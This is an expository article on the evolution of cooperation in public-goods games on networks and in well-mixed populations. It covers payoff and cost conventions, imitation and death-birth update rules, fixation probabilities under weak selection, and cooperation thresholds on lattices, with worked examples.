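# Cooperation in public-goods games on networks when contributions return almost nothing

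## The public-goods game on a graph

A public-goods game is a model of a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits all of them, including those who contribute nothing. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the null model of human cooperation. The game also has uses in biology. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) introduces it with a colony of microbes in which some cells use metabolic resources to release a useful chemical, and the others benefit without contributing.

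In the standard game, a group has G players. A cooperator contributes an amount c to a common pot, and a defector contributes nothing. The pot is multiplied by a factor r and split equally among all G players. If the contributions total n, a cooperator earns r·n/G − c and a defector earns r·n/G. From here on c = 1, so n is the number of cooperators in the group.

Suppose G = 5, r = 3 and two players cooperate by contributing 1 each. The pot of 2 becomes 6, so all five players receive 1.2. The three defectors keep all of it, while the two cooperators net 0.2. If one cooperator defected, each share would fall to 0.6, but that player would still be better off by 0.4. This gain is the same however many others contribute, because each unit returns only r/G, here 0.6, to the player who contributes it. Yet players would earn 2 each if all five cooperated and nothing if all five defected. Whenever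 r lies between 1 and G, each player earns more by defecting, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes.

Cooperators often survive on networks even when players copy more successful members of the population, which would be expected to eliminate cooperation. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues describe networks with very unequal numbers of neighbours on which cooperators take over completely at values of r too low for cooperation to appear on regular networks. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, started their simulations with a single cooperator among defectors, and on some networks cooperation spread to the whole population more often than expected by chance. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *The Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, grew networks from three founding players, and cooperation established itself even when all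 three were defectors. However, new arrivals in their model were cooperators half the time, which gave cooperation much more help than it had in Wang and Su's simulations.

### Overlapping groups

A network, or graph, determines who plays with whom. Each player occupies one node, and links connect it to its k neighbours. Usually, every player hosts one game that all its neighbours join, so a player with k neighbours hosts a group of k + 1. Each player therefore plays in k + 1 games, its own and one hosted by each neighbour, and a network of N players has N games. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, illustrate this with a player who has three neighbours and plays in four games. A player makes a single choice for all its games, so a cooperator contributes to every one and a defector to none.

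These groups include players who are not linked to each other. On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours and takes part in five games with five seats each. These 25 seats belong to 13 different players. The player itself fills five, its four neighbours and the four players diagonally opposite fill two each, and the four players two steps away in a straight line fill one each. The player's earnings thus depend on eight players it is not linked to. Perc and colleagues describe this shared membership as an effective link between unconnected players, and it is one reason a group game on a network does not reduce to a collection of two-player games.

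If players differ in their number of neighbours, the groups differ in size, so the same r gives different values of r/G. With r = 3, a player who contributes one unit gets the whole unit back in a group of three but only a tenth of it in a group of thirty. Miller and Knowles, like many others, divide r by the average group size, but the resulting ratio may match few of the actual groups.

### Scores and costs

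A player in several games needs a single score before anyone can compare it with a neighbour. The accumulated payoff is the sum of what it earned in all its games, and the average payoff is that sum divided by the number of games. Let n_h be the number of cooperators in the group that player h hosts, k_h the number of h's neighbours, and s equal to 1 if the player we are scoring cooperates and 0 if it defects. Its average payoff is

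f = (1/(k + 1)) × Σ (r·n_h/(k_h + 1) − s),

where the sum runs over the player itself and its k neighbours. Without the factor in front, the same expression gives the accumulated payoff.

If every player has the same number of neighbours, choosing between accumulated and average payoffs only rescales them. Otherwise, the choice can change which player ranks higher. A player who nets 0.2 in each of ten games has a higher accumulated payoff than one who nets 0.5 in each of two games (2 versus 1), but a lower average (0.2 versus 0.5). Wang and Su present their main results with averages, which are mathematically convenient, though they regard accumulation as closer to how people and animals collect benefits.

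Cooperators can also contribute a fixed amount per game or a fixed amount in total. Under a fixed cost per game, a cooperator puts one unit into each pot, so one with three neighbours contributes 4 units. Under a fixed cost per individual, it contributes 1 unit in total, a quarter to each pot. A cooperator with 99 neighbours would then add only a hundredth of a unit to each pot. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* gives a reason for allowing this in a two-player game: if the act of giving matters and not the amount, there is no reason to assume that everybody gives the same amount.

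On a regular network, where all players have equally many neighbours, the per-individual rule divides every payoff by k + 1 and changes nothing else, so Miller and Knowles saw no difference between the two cost rules there. On scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours and most have few, they saw markedly more cooperation when each individual's cost was fixed. Comparing values of r from papers with different cost rules is therefore risky for networks where players have different numbers of neighbours.

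### How strategies spread

Payoffs affect the future of the population only through imitation or, in a biological reading, through reproduction. One common rule is pairwise comparison, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed for populations without network structure. In the network version a randomly chosen player i looks at one random neighbour j and copies j's strategy with probability

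1 / (1 + exp(−δ(f_j − f_i))).

Here f_i and f_j are the two payoffs and δ is the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, the probability of copying the neighbour is one half. If the neighbour is ahead by one unit, the probability is 0.5025 at δ = 0.01, about 0.73 at δ = 1 and above 0.9999 at δ = 10. When δ is small, imitation is nearly random, and players often copy neighbours who are doing worse. Physicists usually write the same curve with a noise parameter K, which works like the inverse of δ, so a small K means strong selection.

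Miller and Knowles use a stricter rule, which Manfredi and colleagues also use in the payoff-driven part of their model. A player never copies a neighbour who earns the same or less, and copies a better-off neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Under this rule alone, a cooperator's strategy can spread only if the cooperator earns more than at least one neighbour.

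In death-birth updating, as Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues define it in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Fitness is a baseline plus a contribution from the game or, in Wang and Su's version, exp(δf), where f is the payoff. Suppose the dead player had one cooperating neighbour with a payoff of 2 and three defecting neighbours with a payoff of 1 each. At δ = 0.01, the cooperator fills the place with probability 0.252, compared with 0.25 if payoffs had no effect.

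The payoff of the player who died plays no part in this. Under pairwise comparison a player competes with a direct neighbour, whereas under death-birth updating the competitors are neighbours of the same vacancy and need not be linked to each other. In a public-goods game, direct neighbours always share at least two pots, because each hosts one, while two unlinked neighbours of the same player may share only the pot that player hosts. The fewer pots two competitors share, the more they can differ in how many cooperators they play with.

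Most exact results assume weak selection, with δ far below 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify this by saying that a game is only one of many things that affect an individual's fitness. The assumption is also needed in practice, because Wang and Su note that no efficient method exists for arbitrary selection strength. Under weak selection, payoffs barely affect the population, so one can calculate how strategies drift at random and then add the game as a small correction. Wang and Su report that their predictions can stay qualitatively right as selection becomes stronger, but the thresholds are exact only in the weak limit.

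### Fixation

Players in these models only copy strategies that others already use, so without mutation, full cooperation and full defection are both permanent. Full cooperation lasts even when r is far below G and any single player would gain by no longer contributing, because players don't work out what would happen if they tried something new. Theorists call reaching either state fixation.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that when the game has a stable mixture of the two strategies, the expected time to fixation grows exponentially with population size, so in practice fixation never occurs. Large simulations on lattices often settle into such a mixture. Perc and colleagues recommend lattices of 200 to 1,600 players a side to keep one strategy from dying out by accident. In these studies the critical r is usually the value at which some cooperators survive, so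 it does not show whether cooperators would take over.

In the theory of weak selection, a cooperator's fixation probability is the chance that its strategy spreads to everybody when it starts at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, this probability would be 1/N, because each of the N original players would on average have the same chance of passing on its strategy to everybody. Selection favours cooperation if the game raises the probability above 1/N. This happens when the multiplication factor r exceeds a critical value r*, and Wang and Su derived a way to compute r* for any network.

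Selection can favour a cooperator that is still unlikely to take over. In a population of 100, the benchmark is 1%, so selection favours a cooperator that takes over in 1.1% of runs, even though defectors win the other 98.9%. Wang and Su repeated their simulations between a million and a billion times for each setting, with δ between 0.01 and 0.025, because random variation would otherwise hide such a small departure from 1/N.

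The drop below the benchmark can be much larger. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco considered a two-player prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population of 20, in which a defector's payoff is always 21 points higher than a cooperator's. Drift alone would give a lone cooperator a 5% chance of taking over. Their formula gives a chance of about 0.36% at a selection strength of 0.01, and on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ at a strength of 0.1.

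### A cooperator that outscores its neighbour

Defectors earn more than cooperators in each group, which leaves the question of how a cooperator can ever earn more in total. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, an early version of the same paper, work through a small example group by group. A cooperator with three neighbours plays in four games. One of those neighbours is a defector with two neighbours, who plays in three. The table gives their payoffs, with numerical values for r = 4.5.

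| Host of the group | Size | Cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 4 | 2 | 2r/4 − 1 = 1.25 | 2r/4 = 2.25 |
| The defector | 3 | 1 | r/3 − 1 = 0.50 | r/3 = 1.50 |
| Another neighbour of the cooperator | 5 | 3 | 3r/5 − 1 = 1.70 | not a member |
| The cooperator's third neighbour | 3 | 2 | 2r/3 − 1 = 2.00 | not a member |
| The defector's other neighbour | any | 0 | not a member | 0 |
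| Average payoff | | | 21r/40 − 1 = 1.36 | 5r/18 = 1.25 |

In each of the two groups they share, the defector earns exactly 1 more because only the cooperator contributes. The cooperator can make up the difference in its other two groups, which contain other cooperators, while the defector's third group contains none and yields nothing. The cooperator's average payoff, 21r/40 − 1, exceeds the defector's, 5r/18, when 89r/360 > 1, so r must be greater than 360/89, or about 4.04. At r = 3, the defector's average would still be higher, at 0.83 to the cooperator's 0.58.

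This figure compares two players at one moment in one particular arrangement, so it is not an r*. The advantage is also slight under weak selection. At r = 4.5 and δ = 0.01, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.5003.

The cooperator also isn't making much of a sacrifice. At r = 4.04, its own contributions to the groups of three and four return more to it than it puts in, and across all four groups they return about 1.13 for each unit it contributes.

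With accumulated payoffs, the cooperator in the same arrangement earns 21r/10 − 4 and the defector earns 5r/6, so the cooperator leads once r exceeds 60/19, about 3.16. At r = 3.2, the cooperator earns 2.72 and the defector 2.67. The cooperator would earn more by defecting, because its own contributions cost 4 and return only 3.57 to it. But under pairwise comparison, a defector that compares itself with this cooperator considers only their payoffs, so it is slightly more likely than not to start contributing.

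## Well-mixed populations and the meaning of a near-zero return

On a network, a cooperator can outscore a neighbouring defector only because the two also belong to different groups. The usual benchmark for judging how much a network helps cooperators is a well-mixed population. Groups there form at random, so every player can expect the same mix of cooperators and defectors among its co-players.

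### Random groups

Suppose that a fraction x of a very large population cooperates and that groups of G players form at random. Whatever a player does, on average (G − 1)x of its co-players cooperate, and their contributions bring it r(G − 1)x/G. A defector earns exactly this amount. A cooperator also gets r/G back from its own contribution, for which it pays 1. On average, cooperators are therefore ahead of defectors by

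r/G − 1.

The fraction x has dropped out. If r is below G, cooperators earn less on average whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%. In the replicator equation, the standard description of imitation in very large populations, a strategy grows at a rate proportional to its payoff advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/G − 1).

With G = 5 and r = 3, cooperators fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 23 units of time. With r = 0, the fall takes about 9. A lower r speeds up the decline but does not change the outcome. Hauert (2005) illustrates the same point in *Public goods games* with pairs of players, where cooperators die out even when they start as the great majority. He adds that they die out sooner in larger groups.

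When r exceeds G, cooperators earn more than defectors on average, although defectors still earn more within every mixed group. For example, with G = 5, r = 6 and a population that is half cooperators, each defector in a group with three cooperators earns 3.6 and each cooperator earns 2.6. Across all groups, though, cooperators average 2.6 and defectors 2.4, because a cooperator's group always includes at least its own contribution. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that goes one way within every group goes the other way overall.

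Perc and colleagues give r = G as the point where a well-mixed population switches from defection to cooperation. They use this as the baseline for measuring how much networks help cooperators. For example, cooperators survive at r = 3.74 on a square lattice with groups of five.

### The correction for finite populations

In a finite population, defectors have a slight extra advantage because no player can be its own co-player. If X of the N players cooperate, a cooperator draws its co-players from a pool that contains X − 1 cooperators, and a defector from a pool that contains X. The defector can therefore expect (G − 1)/(N − 1) more cooperators among its co-players. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, calculate the average payoffs for such groups. With a contribution of 1, the cooperators'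 lead becomes

r(N − G)/(G(N − 1)) − 1.

This again does not depend on how many players cooperate. It is positive only if

r > G(N − 1)/(N − G).

For groups of five, the threshold is 5.21 in a population of 100, 6.33 in a population of 20, 9 in a population of 10 and 25 in a population of 6.

Hauert and McAvoy derive the same threshold from the condition that a single cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N under weak selection. They call such a strategy "advantageous" and keep "favoured" for one that is more likely to replace the other strategy than to be replaced by it, but the two conditions coincide in this game with random groups. Because the payoff difference is the same in every state of the population, the threshold also holds under strong selection, which is unusual for an r*. They also let every player host a game and invite G − 1 random others, much as players on a network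 host their neighbours. This changes the average payoffs only by a constant factor, so the threshold is also a suitable benchmark for the network game.

### When everyone shares every pot

As G approaches N, the threshold grows without limit. At G = N, every group contains the whole population, as on a complete graph, where each player is linked to all the others. All N players take part in all N games and receive the same share of every pot, but each cooperator contributes 1 more per game than each defector. Cooperators therefore earn exactly 1 less per game than defectors, whatever the value of r.

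Suppose N = 100 and r = 120. Each unit contributed now returns 1.2 to its contributor, and full cooperation would give every player 119 per game. A cooperator who stopped contributing would lose 0.2 per game, but every other player would lose 1.2, so the defector would earn more than the remaining cooperators. Players who imitate higher earners would then tend to copy the defector. Hauert and McAvoy describe withholding a contribution in this situation as spite that evolution nevertheless favors.

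Wang and Su examined all 12,111 possible networks of three to eight players and found that selection favours cooperation at some value of r on all of them except the complete graphs. The complete graphs show that "self-reciprocity", their term for the share of a contribution that comes back to its contributor, is not enough to make selection favour cooperation. Because imitators do not calculate what their own contributions earn, they respond to self-reciprocity only if the network separates the groups enough for a cooperator's own returns to give it a higher payoff than its neighbours.

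The result depends on players imitating each other. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) analyses players who instead compare their current payoff with what they would earn by switching. In a single group of everyone, such a player has an incentive to cooperate exactly when its multiplication factor exceeds the group size. At r = 120 and N = 100, these players would tend to contribute, while imitators would tend to defect.

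"Well-mixed" can thus refer to models with very different thresholds. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) compare several in *Cooperation in regular lattices*. When each player interacts with the whole population, cooperation dies out for every r. When groups of size G are redrawn at random at each step, cooperation survives only for r > G. In a third version, players earn only from the group they host, and two players about to compare payoffs always belong to each other's groups, while the other members are random. Cooperation then dies out even for r > G, because the cooperator's contribution adds as much to the defector's payoff as to its own, which leaves the defector ahead by the cost of contributing.

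The complete graph is not bad for cooperation in every model. In *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2024), players move along the links and tend to leave groups with many defectors. The paper reports from earlier work that cooperators did best on the complete graph and worst on the star, where all routes pass through one central place. The complete graph gives players the most places to go in that model, whereas in the public-goods game considered here it puts everyone in the same groups.

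### Three ranges of r

A contribution of 1 adds r/G to the payoff of every group member, including the contributor. The contributor therefore gains r/G − 1, and the group as a whole gains r − 1. The contributor's gain changes sign at r = G and the group's at r = 1, which divides r into three ranges. The table shows the effect of one contribution in a group of five.

| r | Change for the contributor | Change for the other four together | Change for the whole group |
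|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.2 | +4.8 | +5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

The last column also gives each player's payoff when all five cooperate. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* uses the same two quantities: a net cost of 1 − r/G for the contributor and a payoff of r − 1 for each player under full cooperation. It assumes r < G so that the game remains a tragedy of the commons.

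If r is above G, a player gains by contributing, whatever the others do. Hauert calls this by-product mutualism, because the benefit to others is a side effect of a choice that already benefits the contributor, and he regards the social dilemma as completely relaxed. Cooperation that spreads in this range needs little explanation, although players who imitate others on a complete graph fail to reach cooperation.

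Between 1 and G lies the social dilemma that most of the literature sets out to explain.

When r is below 1, contributing destroys value. The other members still gain something, but less in total than the contributor loses. At r = 0.5, five cooperators lose 0.5 each, while five defectors break even. Full cooperation is then worse for everyone than full defection, so its spread would not solve any problem for the players.

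An r below 1 also limits how much network structure can help cooperators. In any single game, a cooperator earns at most r − 1, when the whole group cooperates, and a defector earns at least 0. If r < 1 and cooperators pay a fixed cost per game, every cooperator therefore has a negative payoff and no defector does. This holds on any network, however the cooperators cluster, and whether players average their payoffs or add them up. The argument fails under a fixed cost per individual, because a player with many neighbours then contributes little to each game and may receive much more from its neighbours. Selection could then favour some contributions that destroy value.

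### A low r and a low r/G

"Almost no return" can mean that r is close to zero or that r/G is. A low r implies a low r/G, since a group has at least two members, but any r, however large, also gives a low r/G if the group is large enough.

In very large well-mixed populations, r/G alone determines which strategy spreads, while r determines whether full cooperation would leave players better off than full defection. For example, a contributor gets back a hundredth of each unit it contributes (r/G = 0.01) both in a group of 5 with r = 0.05 and in a group of 500 with r = 5. Cooperators therefore trail defectors by 0.99 in both cases and disappear at the same speed. But if everyone cooperated, each member of the small group would lose 0.95, whereas each member of the large group would gain 4.

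The difference matters for any claim that cooperation thrives on tiny returns. In their 2013 review, Perc and colleagues report cooperation on unequal networks at a normalised factor (r divided by the average group size) of 0.3. If players have four neighbours on average, the average group has five members and r is 1.5, so each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to the group. At the same normalised factor, r would be below 1 only if the average group had fewer than three and a third players.

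If r stays fixed while groups grow, the contributor's share shrinks towards zero. With r = 2, a player gets back 0.4 of its contribution in a group of 5 and 0.02 in a group of 100, although full cooperation would give everyone a net payoff of 1 in either case. This is why *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* concludes that cooperation in large groups requires multiplication factors that grow with group size. The contributor's loss rises from 0.6 to 0.98 as the group grows from 5 to 100, but it can never exceed the contribution itself. Once r/G is small, reducing it further therefore adds little to the cooperators' disadvantage.

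### The harmonic mean of a player's groups

Where groups differ in size, no single G determines whether contributing pays. The right average follows from adding up what comes back. If a player has k neighbours and its k + 1 groups have sizes G_0, G_1, …, G_k, one unit in each pot returns

r × (1/G_0 + 1/G_1 + … + 1/G_k)

and costs k + 1. The player therefore gains from its own contributions only if

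r > (k + 1)/(1/G_0 + 1/G_1 + … + 1/G_k).

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the group sizes. Averaging payoffs instead of adding them divides both the return and the cost by k + 1, so the condition stays the same. Splitting a fixed total cost equally among the groups does not change it either.

The cooperator in the worked example above belonged to groups of 4, 5, 3 and 3, whose harmonic mean is 3.58. With accumulated payoffs, it earned more than its defecting neighbour once r exceeded 3.16. For r between 3.16 and 3.58, imitation therefore favoured the cooperator even though it would have earned more by defecting.

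Small groups affect a harmonic mean more than large ones do. A player who belongs to one group of 2 and one of 50 has an arithmetic mean group size of 26, but a harmonic mean of only 3.85. On a star with one central player and 99 others, the central player hosts a group of 100, but its other 99 groups are pairs, so it gains from contributing when r exceeds 2.02. Each outer player belongs to one pair and the group of 100, and gains only when r exceeds 3.92. Dividing r by the size of the central player's own group would wrongly put that player's return near zero.

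Every host has at least one neighbour, so every group has at least two members and the harmonic mean is at least 2. It equals 2 only for two players linked to each other and to nobody else. If r is below 2, contributing therefore reduces the contributor's own payoff on every network, and any advantage for cooperators must come from the contributions of others.

The condition concerns a player's own payoff and does not give r*. On a complete graph, the harmonic mean is N, but r* does not exist. Selection can also favour cooperation when r is below the harmonic mean, most clearly in a model where players move between meeting places.

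### Mixed populations and communities

*Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* (Pires and Broom, 2026) argues that the well-mixed benchmark is incomplete for group games, because random mixing does not determine group size. A population could mix at random in pairs, in threes or in some combination. The paper's model distributes N individuals over M places, and everyone at the same place plays one game together. In a completely mixed population, each individual is equally likely to be at any place, independently of the others, so group sizes vary by chance and some players are alone. The model covers five social dilemmas, including the standard public-goods game, with a reward-to-cost ratio in the role of r.

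For large populations with an average of Q individuals per place, selection favours cooperation in the standard game if

r > Q/(1 − exp(−Q)).

This is again a harmonic mean, now of the sizes of the groups a player can be in. At Q = 1 the threshold is 1.58. It is below 2 because a player can be alone in this model, and a lone cooperator gets back r for every unit it contributes. As places become more crowded, the threshold rises and approaches Q.

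They compare this population with one in which individuals almost always stay at home, in communities of Q players each. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) had already analysed that case and found that the update rule matters but the pattern of links between communities does not. Four of the six rules it studied give a threshold of Q for the standard game. Under these rules, payoffs influence the first step of an update, for example by determining which member of the whole population reproduces. The other two rules, one of which is death-birth updating, give a threshold of Q/2. They choose the first individual at random, and payoffs influence only the second step, which happens locally.

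Communities of two show how that is possible. Suppose that a cooperator and a defector live together and one of them dies. Unless a newcomer arrives from another community, the survivor's strategy fills the empty place, whatever the survivor earned. The defector's higher payoff therefore gives it no advantage within the pair. Payoffs matter when communities compete with each other, where a pair of cooperators, earning r − 1 each, does better than a pair of defectors if r > 1. At r = 1.5, for instance, selection favours cooperation even though each contribution returns 0.25 less to the contributor than it costs.

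A direct comparison at the same Q favors the communities, because players in a completely mixed population experience slightly larger groups. At a density of Q, they meet Q others on average, so their average group size is Q + 1, including themselves. Pires and Broom therefore also compare populations in which players experience the same average group size, which they call a fair comparison. Their formulas give the following thresholds for r.

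| Average group size experienced | Completely mixed | Communities, four rules | Communities, two local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 10 | 5 |

Under four of the rules, communities are now slightly worse for cooperation than complete mixing, because their fixed size removes variation in group size. That variation helps cooperators, since small groups return much more of a contribution. Under the two local rules, communities still lower the threshold, by 35% to 44% at the group sizes in the table. A low threshold in a structured population is therefore weak evidence that structure helps cooperation until one has checked the average group size and the update rule.

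In the charitable prisoner's dilemma, another of their five games, only the other members of the group divide the proceeds of a contribution, so the contributor gets nothing back. Cooperation then never evolves in a completely mixed population, whatever the reward, but it can evolve with communities and death-birth updating. Pires and Broom compare two ways of dividing twelve players who hardly ever leave home, with a reward of 2 for a cost of 1. Selection favoured cooperation in six pairs but not in four groups of three, where weak-selection theory gives a required reward-to-cost ratio above 2.5. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even when the private return is zero, provided that the contributions are worth enough to others.

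### No return at all

If r is zero, contributions return nothing. On a regular graph with average payoffs, every cooperator then earns −1 and every defector earns 0, wherever they are. The probability of full cooperation can therefore be calculated exactly for any strength of selection.

Under pairwise comparison, the number of cooperators can change only when a cooperator compares its payoff with that of a linked defector, or the reverse. On a regular graph, these two comparisons are equally likely. The defector copies the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ)), and the cooperator copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ)). The second probability is exp(δ) times the first, so losing a cooperator is exp(δ) times as likely as gaining one in every state of the population.

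Nothing else about the network affects the result. As *Universality of fixation probabilities in randomly structured populations* (2014) points out, fixation probabilities depend only on the ratio of upward to downward steps, and here the ratio is the same for every arrangement of cooperators. The general formula in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* expresses the probability of fixation from i cooperators as one sum divided by another. With a constant ratio, both are geometric series: the terms 1, exp(δ), exp(2δ) and so on, added up to the i-th term in the numerator and the N-th in the denominator. The probability that everyone ends up cooperating is therefore

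φ_i = (exp(iδ) − 1)/(exp(Nδ) − 1).

For a contribution of c instead of 1, δc replaces δ. The table gives the result for a population of 100.

| Cooperators at the start | No selection | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.58% | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.1% | 0.008% |
| 50 | 50% | 37.8% | 0.67% |
| 99 | 99% | 98.4% | 90.5% |

A lone cooperator whose contributions achieve nothing still takes over about once in 170 attempts at δ = 0.01, and about once in 210,000 at δ = 0.1. Selection is stronger when players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, because a cooperator then loses k + 1 units. On a square lattice, this has the same effect as multiplying δ by five, and a lone cooperator's chance of taking over at δ = 0.01 falls from 0.58% to 0.035%.

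The same formula applies to a complete graph at any r, because cooperators there always earn exactly 1 less than defectors. Full cooperation is therefore no more likely to become established when everybody gains 119 per game from it than when everybody loses 1.

Values of r slightly above zero change little. On a regular graph with average payoffs, the payoff gap between any cooperator and any defector differs from 1 by at most r. With r = 0.05, the gap lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is then between 0.57% and 0.60% on every regular graph with 100 players, so rearranging the links while keeping the graph regular cannot raise it to 1%.

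If players have different numbers of neighbours, the formula is no longer exact, because two linked players are not equally likely to look at each other. Selection still works against cooperation when r is below 1 and the cost per game is fixed, because every cooperator then earns less than every defector. Under pairwise comparison and death-birth updating, a cooperator is therefore always less likely to spread than it would be without selection, and its fixation probability, averaged over starting places, must be below 1/N. Under these rules, r* cannot be lower than 1 on any network, although full cooperation can still arise by drift.

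A simulation that reaches full cooperation at a near-zero r therefore does not show that the network helps. Rare mutations make such outcomes look even more common. Hauert and McAvoy explain that if mutations in both directions are equally frequent, and each mutant has either taken over or died out before the next appears, the share of time the population spends in full cooperation is the cooperators' fixation probability divided by the sum of the cooperators' and defectors' fixation probabilities. With r = 0 and N = 100, this share is 27% at δ = 0.01 and 0.005% at δ = 0.1.

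Selection can favour cooperation without making it likely. In a population of 100 with random groups of five and r = 6, well above the threshold of 5.21, cooperators earn 0.15 more than defectors on average. At δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator has a 1.08% chance of taking over, and with rare mutations the population spends 54% of its time in full cooperation. Even at δ = 1, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is only about 14%, because it can easily disappear in its first few encounters, before anyone imitates it.

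## Lattices and other regular graphs

When everyone has the same number of neighbours, all groups are the same size and nobody can profit from being better connected. Cooperators can still benefit from their location, because players copy their neighbours and so cooperators tend to form clusters. Those inside a cluster share most of their pots with other contributors. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks depends on the players at its edge.

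### The edge of a cluster

Take a square lattice with G = 5 on which everyone to the left of a straight vertical line cooperates and everyone to the right defects. A cooperator at the line plays in five groups. Its own group contains four cooperators, and so do the groups of the cooperators above and below it. The group of the cooperator behind it contains five, and the group of the defector opposite contains one. These add up to 18, so with accumulated payoffs the cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector opposite belongs to groups with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0 cooperators and earns 7r/5. The cooperator leads when

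11r/5 > 5,

or r > 25/11, about 2.27. At r = 3, it earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2, although each unit it contributes returns only 0.6 to it.

No other arrangement on this lattice gives a cooperator a larger payoff advantage over a neighbouring defector, so below r = 2.27 every cooperator earns less than every defector it is linked to. Above 2.27, whether a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector depends on the shape of the boundary between cooperators and defectors. The values below come from Flores and colleagues' formula for comparing any two neighbours. The counts add up the cooperators in all five of a player's groups.

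| Arrangement | Count for the cooperator | Count for the defector | Cooperator leads when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge, players facing each other | 18 | 7 | r > 2.27 |
| Half-finished row of cooperators along the edge: the last cooperator and the next defector in the row | 15 | 10 | r > 5 |
| Lone defector among cooperators | 23 | 20 | r > 8.33 |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 5 | 2 | r > 8.33 |

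At r = 4, for example, cooperators have the advantage across a straight edge, but defectors have it at the end of a half-finished row. Random copying constantly produces such irregular edges, so a cluster needs a higher r to avoid shrinking than it would if its edges stayed straight.

### Survival and takeover in simulations

*Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) simulated this game on lattices of 160,000 to 2.56 million players. Each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Players added up their payoffs and imitated by pairwise comparison. The simulations ran for up to 100,000 rounds, and in each round every player had one chance on average to pass on its strategy.

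Later papers usually quote the thresholds for a noise level of K = 0.5. Perc and colleagues and *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) both report that cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and eliminate defectors only above r = 5.49. This noise level corresponds to a selection strength of δ = 2 for accumulated payoffs or δ = 10 for averages. The latter is a thousand times the δ = 0.01 typical of weak-selection simulations.

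In a well-mixed population, cooperator survival and full cooperation both begin at r = 5. On the lattice, cooperators can survive when a contribution returns only 75% of its cost to the contributor, but full cooperation requires a return of 110%. By this measure, full cooperation is slightly harder to reach on the lattice than in random groups.

The second-to-last row of the table suggests why. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than any of its neighbours until r exceeds 8.33. At r = 5.49 and K = 0.5, it copies a cooperator in only about 3% of comparisons. Copying a lower-earning neighbour in this way can still remove the last defectors, because a defector that converts its neighbours also reduces contributions to the groups it profits from. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) followed 90,000 players for 2,000 generations and found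 that the share of cooperators rose in steps as r increased. The steps came at values of r where cooperators around a particular arrangement of defectors began to earn more than those defectors. Cooperators took over completely only when r was above about 8.3, and the last defectors took a very long time to disappear.

The half-and-half start also affects whether cooperation survives. Flores and colleagues placed a single cluster of cooperators among defectors at r = 4, with almost no noise. A cooperator with at most two cooperating neighbours always died out. Larger clusters sometimes survived, and cooperators then grew to about 54% of the population, the same share as from a half-and-half start. But when a random 10% of players cooperated at the start, cooperation did not survive on the square lattice, because large enough clusters were unlikely to form. The threshold of 3.74 is therefore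 a poor guide to whether a few scattered cooperators can spread.

### How noise moves the thresholds

Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, varied the noise level K on a lattice of 10,000 players, again starting with equal numbers of both strategies. As K rose, the two thresholds moved towards each other, meeting at r = 5 when K was about 10. Noise therefore made it harder for cooperators to survive but easier for them to take over completely. At K = 50, every run ended with only one strategy left, usually cooperation above r = 5 and defection below it. As K rose further, either strategy could win over a wider range of r, and at K = 10,000 the value of r hardly affected which one won.

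Even moderate changes in noise can matter as much as changes to the game. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) reports that shrinking all payoffs to 0.266 of their usual size, which is equivalent to making the noise K nearly four times as large, raises the survival threshold from 3.74 to 4.33.

Szolnoki and colleagues found that the survival threshold for cooperators in groups of five falls steadily as noise decreases. In games between pairs on the same lattice, an intermediate level of noise is best for cooperators, and the threshold returns to r = G when noise is very low or very high. They attribute the difference to the indirect links that shared groups create between players. They found the same pattern on honeycomb lattices and on random regular graphs, where every player has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours.

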